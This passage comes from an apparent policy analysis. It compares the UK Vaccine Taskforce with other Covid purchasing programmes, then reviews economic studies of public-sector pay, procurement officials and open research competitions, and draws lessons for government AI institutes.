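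The coverage figures reflect the health service's work more than the taskforce's, because GPs and pharmacies gave 71% of the injections. The taskforce's contribution was an ample supply, and it may have bought too much. The auditors estimated that Britain needed about 170 million doses up to the end of 2021, or 220 million if every adult had another booster in 2022. The taskforce had orders for 340 million, even after cancelling 60 million doses from the French company Valneva. A surplus is predictable with a portfolio, because a buyer who orders seven vaccines in case six fail will have too many doses if four work.

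### Accountability, conflicts and absent colleagues

Bingham's position was unusual in British government because she set the direction of a programme costing billions, while the business department had to account to Parliament for it. The department and the taskforce did not settle the senior responsible owner's exact responsibilities until November 2020, when the government signed the fifth contract. If a contract had gone badly wrong that summer, Parliament would have had trouble working out who was to blame.

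The taskforce's chair, Kate Bingham, could not spend public money on her own authority. Officials wrote a business case for each contract, the accounting officer assessed it, and four ministers approved it. Her direct line to the Prime Minister seems to have helped her get obstacles removed, but it did not change who had the formal power to commit funds. The head of another agency who had the same direct line but no functioning department would have far less to work with.

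Conflicts of interest were unavoidable once the taskforce decided to hire from the industry it was buying from. By December 2020, 38 people in the taskforce had declared at least one. The department said in its defence that it already had checks in place, and that its personnel staff and the taskforce's programme office shared a register of conflicts every week. Boardman's review, which looked at pandemic purchasing generally, also recommended that government handle conflicts more carefully. A long register may only mean that people were honest about their interests, and it doesn't show whether any of those interests affected a choice of vaccine. The lack of common scores makes such an effect harder to rule out.

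Public Health England made the complaint with the clearest practical consequences. It objected that after the taskforce reorganised in June 2020, no one with experience of running vaccination programmes sat on its senior boards. This mattered because the choice of vaccine largely determined how the health service would have to deliver it. The Pfizer vaccine, for example, was difficult to take to a care home with thirty residents because it had to be kept between −80°C and −60°C, came in packs of 975 doses, and lasted only five days once thawed.

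NHS England told the auditors that the taskforce had consulted it regularly throughout, but it joined the programme board only in September. By August the health department, NHS England and Public Health England had each set up its own deployment board, and the health secretary then put one official from NHS England in charge of deployment. The rollout met all its main targets up to July 2021, so the late start did no obvious lasting damage. It may have wasted effort and reduced goodwill, which are harder for auditors to measure.

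A small unit gets much of its speed from involving fewer people in decisions, so the taskforce's design partly caused this problem. The taskforce had time to correct it because the vaccines were still in trials.

### Factories and the capability left behind

Besides getting doses, the taskforce was supposed to help build a permanent British vaccine industry large enough to support the response to a future pandemic. Domestic factories would also protect supplies if other countries banned exports.

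In May 2020 the government announced £93 million to expand the Vaccine Manufacturing and Innovation Centre and to open it in summer 2021, a year early. By August the date had slipped to the first quarter of 2022, so the money had brought completion forward by two or three months. The government expected the finished centre to be able to make 70 million doses in four months. It also initially budgeted £38 million for a temporary facility to make 40 million doses by the end of 2020. Officials later decided they no longer needed the facility for that purpose, and by December they had committed £9 million to the project, for training and equipment.

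The department replied that nobody could have known in the spring which vaccines would need which factories. For example, AstraZeneca's partnership with the University of Oxford took over manufacturing that the government had expected to pay for separately. On this view, cutting the temporary facility from £38 million to £9 million looks like good management, similar to how an ARPA programme manager treats a project that is no longer needed. The delay to the permanent centre is harder to defend this way, because its purpose was to be available whichever vaccine succeeded.

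Later events strengthen the criticism. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) drew on oral evidence from Dix, a former chair of the taskforce, that the government had abandoned the manufacturing centre. Dix had also described a failed attempt during the pandemic to agree a deal for GSK, Britain's second-biggest drug company, to make Covid vaccines in the country. The families' group speaks for people with strong reasons to be angry with the government, but here it relied on Dix, whose reputation gained nothing from the admission.

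The science department described the taskforce as a temporary unit in its evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The health department took over the taskforce's purchasing in August 2021, and in 2022 ministers split its remaining work between the UK Health Security Agency and the Office for Life Sciences. Keeping an emergency team of 200 people indefinitely would have been expensive, and many of the outsiders had jobs to return to. But a government that disbands such a team loses the team's contacts and its knowledge of how to negotiate purchase contracts.

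Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* warned that the country must not allow the capability it had in 2020 to wither. To help prevent this, Hallett recommended a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee Britain's readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines. In October 2026, six and a half years after the taskforce began, ministers replied to all five of Hallett's recommendations in the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026). A standing panel would preserve some expertise and contacts, though an advisory panel is very different from a team that signs contracts.

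### How much of the success was the taskforce's

Hallett praised the taskforce's work as excellent and wanted future pandemic plans to include specialist taskforces that the government could set up quickly. But she listed the taskforce as only one of six causes of the vaccines' success, alongside decades of research around the world, British science and clinical research, existing expert networks, the government's willingness to pay before it knew what would work, and the medicines regulator's approach. When the report came out, Prime Minister Starmer (2026) credited the life sciences industry, the universal health system and the dedication of its staff.

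Several of these causes were at work before the taskforce existed. Scientists had spent years on messenger RNA, often hoping to make cancer vaccines. The health department called for Covid vaccine research in February 2020, and by March it was supporting six projects, one of which became the AstraZeneca vaccine. Before the taskforce began, the business department already had plans to put up to £328 million into manufacturing. An ordinary department would therefore have had earlier work to build on.

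Science and regulation saved far more time than faster approval of contracts did. Companies normally run three phases of clinical trials one after another, over several years, and then apply for approval. For Covid they overlapped the phases, and the regulator, over which the taskforce had no authority, examined the data as it came in. Manufacturers started large-scale production before approval, with funding from the taskforce. The taskforce also spent £96 million on clinical trials up to October 2021, partly to attract companies to run them in Britain.

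In vaccines, at least, Britain had a strong regulator, public research funding and a health service that could reach almost everyone, although Mazzucato and Kattel argue that decades of contracting out had left the British state weak. The taskforce also brought in about 80 outsiders within eight months, adding some expertise quickly. The reviews describe these outsiders building on public institutions that already worked, and don't show how the same people would have done in a country without such institutions.

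Estimates of lives saved measure the effect of the vaccines, so they don't show how much the taskforce contributed. The UK Health Security Agency estimated that vaccination in England had prevented up to 128,000 deaths by September 2021. Hallett cited a study that put the number at almost 450,000 by March 2023 among people aged 25 or older in England, and over 25,000 in Scotland. The first estimate assumed no other measures, such as social distancing. Without vaccines, the government would surely have kept more restrictions in place, leading to fewer deaths than the estimate implies but more economic damage.

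The taskforce's share of the 128,000 prevented deaths depends on how much delay it avoided. Spread evenly over the nine and a half months after the first injection, those deaths come to about 13,000 a month, so vaccinating a month later might have prevented about a tenth fewer deaths. The real number could be well above or below that because infections came in waves. None of the official reviews estimates the delay. Britain started vaccinating before any other European country, but an early regulatory decision would help to explain that even if the purchasing had been ordinary.

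The reviews are much better evidence of what happened inside the government. Auditors could see confidential contracts and check who had approved them, and the Inquiry could question the people involved. The 2020 audit is especially useful because the auditors did much of their work before anyone knew whether a vaccine would work. It is also the more critical of the two audits, and most of the complaints about boards, scoring and responsibilities come from it.

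Later evidence is not necessarily false, but it is more exposed to hindsight, because people who know that a risky decision succeeded tend to remember it as a sound one. When Bingham appeared in January 2025, the lawyer questioning her for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) began by calling the success of the vaccination programme largely "self-evident". Witnesses were also describing events from more than four years earlier, and they already knew the outcome. Bingham (2025) explained in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* that the government's legal department had helped her prepare her written account.

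The choice of this case is biased in a similar way. People study the taskforce, and later governments have copied it for AI, because the vaccines worked. In June 2020, the most pessimistic official estimate was a 74% chance of failure. If the effort had failed, auditors might well have listed the same advance payments, uncapped indemnities, informal recruitment and unusual chair as causes.

A comparison with a similar programme would help, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) heard a preliminary one. In a closing speech, a lawyer complained that the government's programme for Covid treatments had been slower and more bureaucratic than its vaccine programme.

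## Comparisons between Covid programmes

At about the time the British government created the Vaccine Taskforce, it set up a second taskforce to find drugs for people who already had Covid. Other officials were buying masks and gowns, the United States soon started its own vaccine programme, and the European Union bought vaccines for 27 countries. All these programmes responded to the same virus in the same months, so comparing them is a rough way to find out which design features mattered.

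### A taskforce inside the health department

The Therapeutics Taskforce began in early April 2020 as an ordinary part of the health department. In *Witness Statement of Charlotte Taylor*, Taylor (2025) described herself as a career civil servant who arrived on a three-month loan after working on Brexit at the Cabinet Office. She became director that July and stayed for three years. Taylor reported to a director general in the department, whereas Bingham reported to the Prime Minister. She described her taskforces as directorates that were "not independent as such", and the department's commercial team signed their contracts.

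The Therapeutics Taskforce's early work was modest. The UK government's *Therapeutics Taskforce Specification* lists four priority drugs for trials and a single email address for proposals. Officials began with existing drugs because nobody had a new one ready. On 16 June 2020, researchers running RECOVERY, a large trial in British hospitals, announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Within hours, it was standard treatment for eligible patients across the country. By March 2021 it had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide, according to figures Hallett cited.

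The taskforce deserves only a little of the credit for this. Before it existed, the RECOVERY trial had begun enrolling patients, in March 2020, and officials had decided to stockpile dexamethasone. But the taskforce worked closely with the researchers, which helped the health service act on the trial's result the same day.

Being inside the health department probably made this kind of preparation easier for Taylor's team. Ronapreve, an antibody treatment, had to be given intravenously, and the health service had nowhere suitable to give it to outpatients. The team spotted the problem early and planned for new clinics while the company was still seeking approval. The Vaccine Taskforce, which was in the business department, drew complaints that it had left experienced vaccination staff off its senior boards.

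### Buying antivirals

In April 2021 the Prime Minister announced an Antivirals Taskforce, which aimed to have two Covid pills by winter. The government now had a model to copy, and it chose a chair from industry, Eddie Gray, who had run GSK's European drugs business. Gray told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he was available from early April but started only on 1 June, because of a formal application process and a long exchange of letters about his authority. He estimated that the appointment used up a quarter of the project's time, and he felt that the department kept trying to weaken the chair's powers.

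Gray praised the outside experts and the two negotiators, who had both worked on vaccines, but he was less happy with the staff below them. In a group of 80 or 90 people he found one PhD and a handful of science degrees, whereas about two in five of the Vaccine Taskforce's staff came from outside the civil service. He also believed that his taskforce was independent of the department. This is hard to reconcile with Taylor's description, although she did say that an external chair gave the programme considerable freedom over strategy.

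The Vaccine Taskforce had a much larger and longer budget than the antivirals programme. Little (2025) explained in *Module 4 Corporate Witness Statement of His Majesty's Treasury* that the Treasury gave the taskforce a three-year limit of £5.3 billion and eventually raised it to £9.35 billion. Such a long commitment was very unusual outside a normal spending review, and it let the taskforce sign several contracts knowing it might have to pay for more than one. The antivirals budget was £621.5 million for a single year.

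Planners had based that figure on what Britain paid for flu drugs around 2009, when those drugs were already approved and in mass production. Then in June 2021 the US government agreed to pay $700, or about £500, for each course of molnupiravir, Merck's Covid pill. At that price the whole British budget would have bought

£621.5 million ÷ £500 ≈ 1.2 million courses,

with nothing left for trials or delivery. Little recalled that the first doses of molnupiravir were going to cost almost 50 times the original estimate. The taskforce's first assessment, for widespread use, came to £11.5 billion.

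The taskforce then narrowed its plans to high-risk patients and spent the autumn arguing with the Treasury. On 30 August Gray recommended buying 1.8 million courses of molnupiravir and 250,000 of Paxlovid, Pfizer's pill. He wrote to the health secretary several times and then to the Prime Minister, whose office approved 480,000 courses of molnupiravir on 26 September, about a quarter of what he had recommended. After the Omicron variant arrived in late November, Treasury ministers at first refused to fund more pills, then reluctantly agreed. By 19 December the taskforce had a deal for another 4.25 million courses of the two drugs.

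Ministers later told Parliament that Britain had secured more oral antivirals per head than any other European country (Parallel Parliament, 2022). It needed far fewer, because Omicron was milder than many had feared and most people had been vaccinated. PANORAMIC, a British trial that the taskforce helped to commission, found that antivirals shortened symptoms but did not reduce hospital admissions or deaths. The department's economic case had assumed a 70% cut in admissions, based on a study that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

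Britain bought 4.98 million courses (730,000 plus 4.25 million), and patients took some of them. Little counted all 4.98 million as unused and put their cost at over £3 billion, which, at about £600 a course, looks like the price of the whole order. The loss was therefore probably smaller, though Treasury officials expected it to exceed £1 billion.

The antiviral and vaccine purchases were both insurance, so the quality of each decision depends on what people knew at the time. The outcomes alone don't show that the Treasury was right to be slow and sceptical about antivirals but fast and generous about vaccines. If Omicron had evaded the vaccines and killed more people, the December antiviral order would have looked far-sighted. Gray said that Britain had escaped harm from the budget process through good fortune.

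The two programmes also took different risks. The government risked losing some of its advance payments for vaccines. Taylor said Britain bought no treatments still in development, and agreed prices that it would pay only after approval. This protected taxpayers from paying for a drug that did not work, but not from buying too much of an approved one. None of the antiviral contracts let Britain sell surplus doses back to the manufacturer.

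### Did treatments lack priority?

Clinically Vulnerable Families, a campaign group, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that treatments had been the "poor relation" of vaccines. Its lawyer cited three senior figures in support. Kate Bingham had said that the health department had "zero appetite" for protecting patients whose immune systems could not respond to a vaccine. Clive Dix, her successor at the Vaccine Taskforce, had seen less enthusiasm for buying antivirals than vaccines. Sajid Javid, health secretary from June 2021, had said that vaccines had an almost unlimited budget while antivirals had no overall budget.

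These claims come from participants, some of whom had a stake in the comparison. Javid's claim is too strong because both programmes had budgets, though the vaccine spending limit was eventually about 15 times the first antivirals budget. Taylor, who had no obvious reason to criticise her own programme, agreed that vaccines got more resources and more attention from ministers.

The Inquiry's judgement was more favourable. Hallett counted the discovery of an effective treatment among the pandemic's successes, along with the vaccines. She wanted future plans to include taskforces for both treatments and vaccines. Her criticisms were about access, because some patients could not tell whether they were eligible for antivirals.

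Much of the argument was about Evusheld, an AstraZeneca antibody drug meant to prevent infection in people whom vaccines might not protect. The Vaccine Taskforce handled it first, in case the vaccines failed. Once the vaccines worked, the taskforce began to withdraw, and responsibility passed to Taylor's side. Britain never bought the drug for general use. Dix thought the real reason was cost. Taylor denied that cost had decided it, and the RAPID C-19 Oversight Group (2022), which advised on access to Covid drugs, concluded that the data were too weak to justify an emergency purchase. The United States did buy Evusheld but later withdrew it as new variants made it less effective. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry quoted England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, as saying that most of these patients had responded to vaccines after all.

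Evusheld is therefore weak evidence that a more independent taskforce would have got better results. It is better evidence that a body with one clear mandate has little reason to keep a product that no longer serves it, even if some patients still need that product. In hindsight, Taylor thought Evusheld would have been better off staying with the Vaccine Taskforce if the taskforce had been in the health department, though she expected that the decision would have been the same.

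### Emergency freedom without the means to use it

The officials who bought protective equipment had plenty of freedom. By the end of July 2020, British departments had signed pandemic contracts worth £18 billion, including £10.5 billion awarded without competition, according to a National Audit Office investigation published that November. Masks, gowns and gloves made up most of the total.

The results of buying protective equipment were much worse. In the *Module 5 Report*, Hallett (2026) found that governments in the UK spent about £14.9 billion on it and wasted almost £10 billion of that. She credited the buyers with getting equipment at the speed and scale needed while prices rose daily. But the national stockpile was inadequate and partly out of date, and officials had no tested plan for replacing it.

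In its 2020–21 accounts, the health department wrote down the value of its protective equipment by £8.7 billion, more than half of it because market prices had fallen since it bought the stock. Freedom to buy quickly can't prevent this kind of loss and may well increase it, since every government with the same freedom is bidding for the same equipment.

The programme's most notorious feature was the High Priority Lane, a separate queue for offers that came through ministers, members of Parliament and senior officials. The National Audit Office found that 47 of the 493 suppliers in this lane won contracts (nearly 10%), compared with 104 of the 14,892 in the ordinary lane (0.7%). A lane reserved for the most credible offers should have a higher success rate, so the gap doesn't prove favouritism. But the team had recorded who referred the supplier in only about half of the cases, which made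 it hard to check afterwards whether a firm had entered the lane because of its credibility or its connections.

Hallett concluded that connected suppliers had received favourable treatment. She called the lane misguided and said that no government should repeat it. Officials had set it up under intense pressure from ministers, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report* statement. But the Inquiry identified no cronyism or corruption in the final decisions to award contracts (press release, *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE*). That finding is incomplete for now because Hallett has withheld a chapter on one supplier, PPE Medpro, to protect a criminal investigation (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Module 5 'In Brief' summary*, 2026).

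### What the vaccine buyers had

The vaccine team also relied on personal contacts and had its own conflicts of interest. These did less damage than in equipment buying, probably because specialists then examined each company's trial data and manufacturing plans. The equipment buyers had few people who could make equivalent checks. Hallett found that too few officials had experience of buying healthcare equipment in an emergency, and that there was no adequate guide to the regulations a mask or gown had to meet.

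The equipment team also had more than 15,000 offers to check, many from firms that had never sold medical goods, while the vaccine team started with about 190 candidates. Vaccine buyers could estimate demand from the number of adults and the doses each would need, but equipment buyers had to supply more than 58,000 locations without good data on what each one had in stock or how fast it was using supplies. This helps to explain both the shortages and the surplus of equipment.

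The programmes also approved contracts differently. Four ministers considered every vaccine contract. For healthcare equipment, the official David Williams told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he had been involved in only about ten contracts, because two colleagues approved the great majority, which were worth less than £100 million each. Ministers could hardly have read thousands of business cases. The UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020) called it "inconceivable" that it could have secured its portfolio without measures including a special process for approving spending. The taskforce was assessing its own work, but the equipment programme gives the claim some support. The vaccine programme combined faster rules with a small number of decisions and people able to judge them.

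The medicines regulator provided another check on vaccines once they were ready to leave the factory. A vaccine that failed its trials never reached patients, but a hospital might discover that a gown was unsuitable only when it opened the box.

Dunton (2026) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that Hallett recommended governments train a permanent pool of officials in emergency buying. This fits Mazzucato and Kattel's argument that capability has to exist before the crisis. Hallett was more positive than they were about ventilators, one of their examples, which she counted among the areas where government had worked well with British manufacturers.

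### Operation Warp Speed

President Trump's administration announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a joint programme of the US health and defence departments. Its two leaders divided the work according to their experience. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GSK, was chief scientific adviser and was responsible for choosing the vaccines. General Gustave Perna, who had run the US Army's supply organisation, was chief operating officer and managed the logistics. The programme's budget started at around $10 billion and grew to about $18 billion by the end of the year.

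Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies. The US government paid for large trials and for production before approval, but its support varied by company. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development as well as an order for doses. Pfizer took no development money, but agreed in July 2020 to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, which the government would pay only if the regulator authorised the vaccine.

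The Pfizer deal was an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The government ordered Moderna's doses under a conventional contract, signed about three weeks later. The regulator authorised the two vaccines one week apart in December. The more flexible agreement may have helped to bring in a company wary of government terms, but it can't have been essential for speed.

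Help with factories was probably more distinctive. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in February 2021 that vaccine makers had been short of capacity, materials and trained workers. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, and the defence department arranged to lend 16 quality-control staff to two plants. Officials also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first. Even a skilled negotiator cannot get that priority from a reluctant firm, and few other governments could have used such a power over so many of the relevant suppliers.

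The support did not always work. In early 2021, workers at a Baltimore factory run by Emergent BioSolutions, where the government had paid to reserve capacity, contaminated up to 15 million doses' worth of the Janssen vaccine.

American vaccination began on 14 December 2020, six days after Britain's. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of that month but reached about 3 million, partly because state and local health services had to give the injections with little extra money. Auditors counted 63.7 million doses released by 31 January 2021, compared with the programme's original goal of 300 million by that month. This was still very fast by the standards of earlier vaccines.

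In July 2021 the Government Accountability Office reported that three departments had committed at least $12.5 billion through other transaction agreements in response to the pandemic. It found that the health department had wrongly reported some of its agreements as ordinary contracts, which made it harder for Congress and the public to see how much money had been committed under the looser rules. This is a milder version of the British problem with referrals. Emergency buyers have little time to keep records, and poor records make it hard to show that they used their freedom well.

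Harvard Medical School's *HMS Task Force Proposal for MCMx* (2021) credited Operation Warp Speed with showing the value of leadership and of managing a vaccine from research to delivery. It also criticised the programme as reactive and temporary, and proposed a permanent federal authority. Impermanence was also a problem for the Vaccine Taskforce, whose work ministers split up in 2022.

### Joint buying in the European Union

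The European Commission published its vaccine strategy in June 2020, after Britain and the United States had started. Member states agreed to buy together, so that large and small countries would not bid against each other. Officials from the Commission and seven national governments negotiated the contracts, and a board representing all the member states supervised the negotiations. The EU concluded its contract with Pfizer and the German company BioNTech in November, four months after the United States.

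The European Court of Auditors reviewed the EU's vaccine purchases in 2022. It found that the EU had started later than Britain and the United States but had eventually secured enough doses. By November 2021 the Commission had signed contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses. That is about ten doses per resident, twice as many as Britain had ordered per head.

The EU ran into supply problems in the first half of 2021. By the end of March, AstraZeneca had delivered roughly a quarter of the doses the EU had expected by then. The auditors found that the negotiators did not fully examine potential production problems until after they had signed most of the contracts. The contracts also had no specific provisions for supply disruptions, so the Commission had little leverage. It took AstraZeneca to court, but legal action could not quickly increase production. The Commission set up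 a group to help with industrial production only in February 2021, nine months after Operation Warp Speed had begun.

The EU's one power that didn't depend on a contract was to restrict exports. From late January 2021, companies needed permission to export vaccines from the EU, and in March Italy used the new rules to block 250,000 AstraZeneca doses from going to Australia. This kept some doses in Europe but didn't increase production.

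The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, led the preliminary negotiations for the largest contract, a 2021 deal with Pfizer and BioNTech for up to 1.8 billion doses. The auditors asked for records of those talks, but the Commission provided none. Her direct involvement may have helped to close the deal, but it also kept the auditors from examining the most important part of the negotiation.

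The European Commission had a signed contract with AstraZeneca and had paid in advance, but it still could not make the company deliver on time. An AI institute could face the same problem with any agreement, and it has less to enforce if its access to models is voluntary.

### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Leadership | Buying | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Vaccine Taskforce | Biotechnology investor reporting to the Prime Minister | Advance payments for several unapproved vaccines | Limit of £9.35 billion | First injection on 8 December 2020, later a surplus |
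| UK treatments and antivirals | Career official, joined in 2021 by a chair from industry | Prices agreed in advance, payment only after approval | £621.5 million at first for antivirals, later over £3 billion | Dexamethasone in use within hours, two antivirals by February 2022, many courses unused |
| UK protective equipment | Improvised teams across government | Direct contracts, often without competition | £14.9 billion | Large volumes, almost £10 billion wasted |
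| Operation Warp Speed | Vaccine scientist and army general | Flexible and ordinary contracts, help with factories | About $18 billion | First injection on 14 December 2020, early delivery targets missed |
| EU joint purchase | Commission with negotiators from seven countries | Advance purchase contracts for all members | Contracts worth €71 billion | Injections from late December 2020, shortages in early 2021, then a surplus |

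All the programmes had loose purchasing rules in some form, so these rules do not distinguish the successes from the failures. The buyers' expertise matches the results more closely. The two fastest vaccine programmes both had someone from the industry in charge of choosing products, and the protective equipment programme had the least relevant expertise. But the Antivirals Taskforce had an experienced chair and good advisers and still ended up with far too many pills.

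The table can't show how much the taskforces' design affected their results, because the science of vaccines and antivirals differed too much. The spike protein proved a good target for vaccines. Antivirals had no such advantage, because laboratories had largely stopped looking for them after earlier outbreaks such as SARS faded. BloombergQuint's *Britain Moves On to the Next Big Covid Problem* noted in 2021 that buyers of antivirals had fewer options because they were limited to existing drugs. Giving Taylor's taskforce Bingham's job title and budget in April 2020 would not have created the missing drugs.

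The success of the vaccines also affected the antivirals programme. It reduced the number of people who needed antivirals, and Little thought that it also weakened companies' reasons to develop new treatments. The Treasury had more reason to take risks in 2020, when lockdowns were costing the economy billions, than in late 2021, when most adults had some protection. Some of the gap between the programmes that participants attributed to a lack of independence may have arisen because the antivirals programme came second.

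The programmes also differed in their budgets and markets. The United States could spend $18 billion and had much of the industry at home. Britain was buying for 67 million people and the EU for nearly 450 million, so a factory problem that delayed a few million doses mattered more to Britain. Buyers of protective equipment faced peak prices for goods that hospitals needed that week, whereas vaccine buyers had months to negotiate over products that did not yet exist.

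The five programmes differ in at least five large ways, so no comparison can isolate the effect of one feature. The most informative comparison is probably between the British vaccine and equipment programmes, because the same government ran both in the same months and relaxed the rules for both. The vaccine team still had an easier job in one important respect, because it had to make a few very good decisions while the equipment team had to make thousands of adequate ones. AI institutes test a small number of models from a small number of companies, so in this respect they look more like the vaccine team.

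## Statistical studies of hiring, purchasing and research agencies

Economists have come closer than the Covid comparisons to isolating the effect of a single feature, by studying cases where pay, staff or purchasing rules varied by chance, or nearly so, while the rest stayed much the same. Their studies cover community workers in poor parts of Mexico, Russian officials buying boots and medicines, and small firms hoping to sell to the US Air Force. The findings are therefore firmer than those from the Covid reviews, but the settings are less like an AI institute.

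### Higher pay in Mexico

In the summer of 2011, Mexico's government was hiring 350 people to work in 167 of its poorest municipalities, identifying and reporting missing public services. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) describes an experiment in this recruitment drive. The government advertised the jobs in 106 places and randomly assigned the salary offered in each: 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 places and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. More than 2,200 people took a three-hour exam on their reasoning, personality and motivation. Recruiters then offered jobs to randomly selected eligible candidates.

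Because salaries were assigned at random, any consistent difference between the two groups of places should be due to pay. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| | At 3,750 pesos | Effect of offering 5,000 pesos | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants per place | 18.1 | +4.7 | −4.0 to +13.4 |
| Applicants' previous monthly wage | 3,480 pesos | +819 pesos | +477 to +1,162 |
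| Score on a 12-question reasoning test | 8.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 to +0.9 |
| Share of job offers that led to a hire | 42.9% | +15.1 points | +4.5 to +25.7 |

Raising pay by a third clearly attracted people who had earned more in their previous careers, and filled more jobs. It may also have brought in more applicants, but the confidence interval includes zero. Because higher pay also changed who applied, the 15-point rise in hires does not exactly measure the effect of offering the same candidates more money. Dal Bó and colleagues put that effect at between 5 and 41 points.

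Few of the extra hires were people who would otherwise have refused the job. Offers came three or four weeks after the exam, and recruiters never reached about a third of the people they had chosen. Higher pay cut that share by 13.5 percentage points but barely changed outright refusals. Some of the missing candidates had presumably found other work. If so, a slow employer that also pays badly loses candidates to both the delay and the low pay, a risk for any government trying to hire AI researchers.

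Applicants in the better-paid places scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about commitment to public service, although fewer of them had done charity work in the past year. Governments sometimes fear that better pay will attract people who care less about public service, and the questionnaire results do not support that. The experiment did not measure how well anyone did the job, so it shows that better pay improves the pool of recruits, but not whether it improves their work.

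To see how far this carries to an AI institute, it helps to use a simplified version of Dal Bó and colleagues' own model, in which a candidate takes the job if

salary + value the candidate puts on public service ≥ best outside offer.

The average applicant in Mexico had last earned 4,276 pesos. If that was also the best outside offer, an applicant would have needed enough public spirit to give up 526 pesos at the lower salary of 3,750, but none at the higher salary of 5,000. Now suppose that a researcher could earn 400 at an AI company and 100 at an institute, in arbitrary units. Raising the institute's salary by a third, which closed the whole gap in Mexico, would only reduce this gap from 300 to 267.

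The Mexican estimate is therefore a poor guide to what a pay rise would do for an AI institute. Even the lower salary in Mexico exceeded what roughly 65% of people in the area earned, whereas an AI institute recruits from the best-paid part of its labour market. It has to find people who value the work itself very highly, and a modest rise probably changes few of their decisions.

Higher pay might still help fill unattractive posts. In Mexico, about 80% of the candidates whom recruiters reached accepted a job within 100 kilometres of home, whichever salary they were offered. Beyond 200 kilometres, acceptance stayed near 80% at the higher salary but fell to 25% at the lower one. Slow security vetting or limits on what staff can publish might deter candidates from an AI institute as distance did in Mexico.

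### The same rules and different officials

Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, measured how much it matters who does a job, using 16 million purchases of standard goods by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. The buyers all followed the same federal rules and used online auctions won by the lowest approved bid, so the price paid for a given item is a reasonable measure of how well the buyer did.

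An official may pay high prices because they work for a remote hospital that few suppliers want to serve. Best and colleagues could separate the official's effect on prices from the organisation's because the average official in their data bought for five organisations, and the average organisation worked with about five officials. If a school starts paying less as soon as a new official takes over its purchases, and the same official also pays low prices when buying for other organisations, the official is probably the reason.

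They found 65,000 such changes. Replacing an official from the worst quarter with one from the best cut prices by 18% on average, and the opposite change raised them by a similar amount. Prices had not been rising or falling before the changes. The similar size of the two effects is evidence against a possible bias in the method, which would arise if organisations picked officials who suited them unusually well. In that case, switches to a better official would have changed prices by more than switches to a worse one.

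The best-known result is that officials and their organisations together account for 39% of the variation in prices, in roughly equal shares. This figure is easy to misread because it compares standard deviations, while statisticians usually measure the share explained by comparing variances, which are the squares of standard deviations. After allowing for the item and the month, the standard deviation of (log) prices was 1.28, and that of the combined effect of officials and organisations was 0.49, or 38% as large. Comparing variances gives a share of only about 15%. Another method in the same paper gives a standard deviation of 0.66 for the combined effect, which raises the share of variance to about 27%.

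Best and colleagues estimate that bringing the worst quarter of officials and organisations up to the level of the 75th percentile would save around 12% of spending, or $10 billion a year. Officials who paid less also tended to have fewer delays, cost overruns and complaints, so they weren't getting lower prices by accepting worse performance from suppliers.

The better officials had run more auctions, specialised in particular products and attracted more bidders. Measures of regional corruption predicted very little. In one purchase of winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov, the official disqualified a firm because its application didn't give the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids followed, and the orphanage paid nearly the maximum price.

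A change in the rules also had very different effects depending on who applied it. Russia favoured domestic goods in certain categories for parts of each year by paying winning bidders who supplied foreign goods only 85% of their bid. Best and colleagues compared prices for these goods with prices for others, before and after the preference took effect. The preference cut prices by 12% under the least effective quarter of officials, probably because it attracted bids from local firms that would otherwise have stayed away. It cut them by only 0.7% under the most effective quarter, who already had plenty of bidders. A government that copies a successful agency's purchasing rules can't assume it will get the same results with different staff.

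An AI institute makes few purchases like these, and the prices Russian buyers paid can't be used to calculate how much its testers differ in skill. Testers may well differ more than the buyers do, since finding a hidden ability in a model takes more ingenuity than running an auction. In Russia, individuals and the organisations they worked for each accounted for half of the effect, which is a useful warning for an institute that puts all its effort into recruiting stars.

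### Open competitions at the US Air Force

The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme pays small firms to develop new technology. The Air Force used to run its part by asking for very specific things, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it added open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared how the two kinds of award affected the firms that won them.

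Howell and colleagues estimated the effect of an award by comparing firms just above and just below the cutoff for winning one, a method called regression discontinuity. Comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the effect, because judges try to choose the better firms, which would have won more contracts anyway. Suppose a competition has money for 20 awards. The firms ranked 20th and 21st may be a point apart in score, so they are probably about equally good, but only one gets an award. If 30% of firms just above such cutoffs later win a military contract, compared with 20% of firms just below, the award probably caused the 10-percentage-point difference.

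The method fails if evaluators can raise a favoured firm's score above the funding cutoff. At the Air Force, several evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined the cutoff. Manipulated scores would have produced a cluster of firms just above the cutoff, and there was none. Firms on either side were also similar in 11 characteristics when they applied, including their earlier contracts and patents.

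The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. The study followed them for at least three years.

| What happened later | Effect of winning an open competition | Effect of winning a conventional one |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | +11.4 points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | No significant effect |
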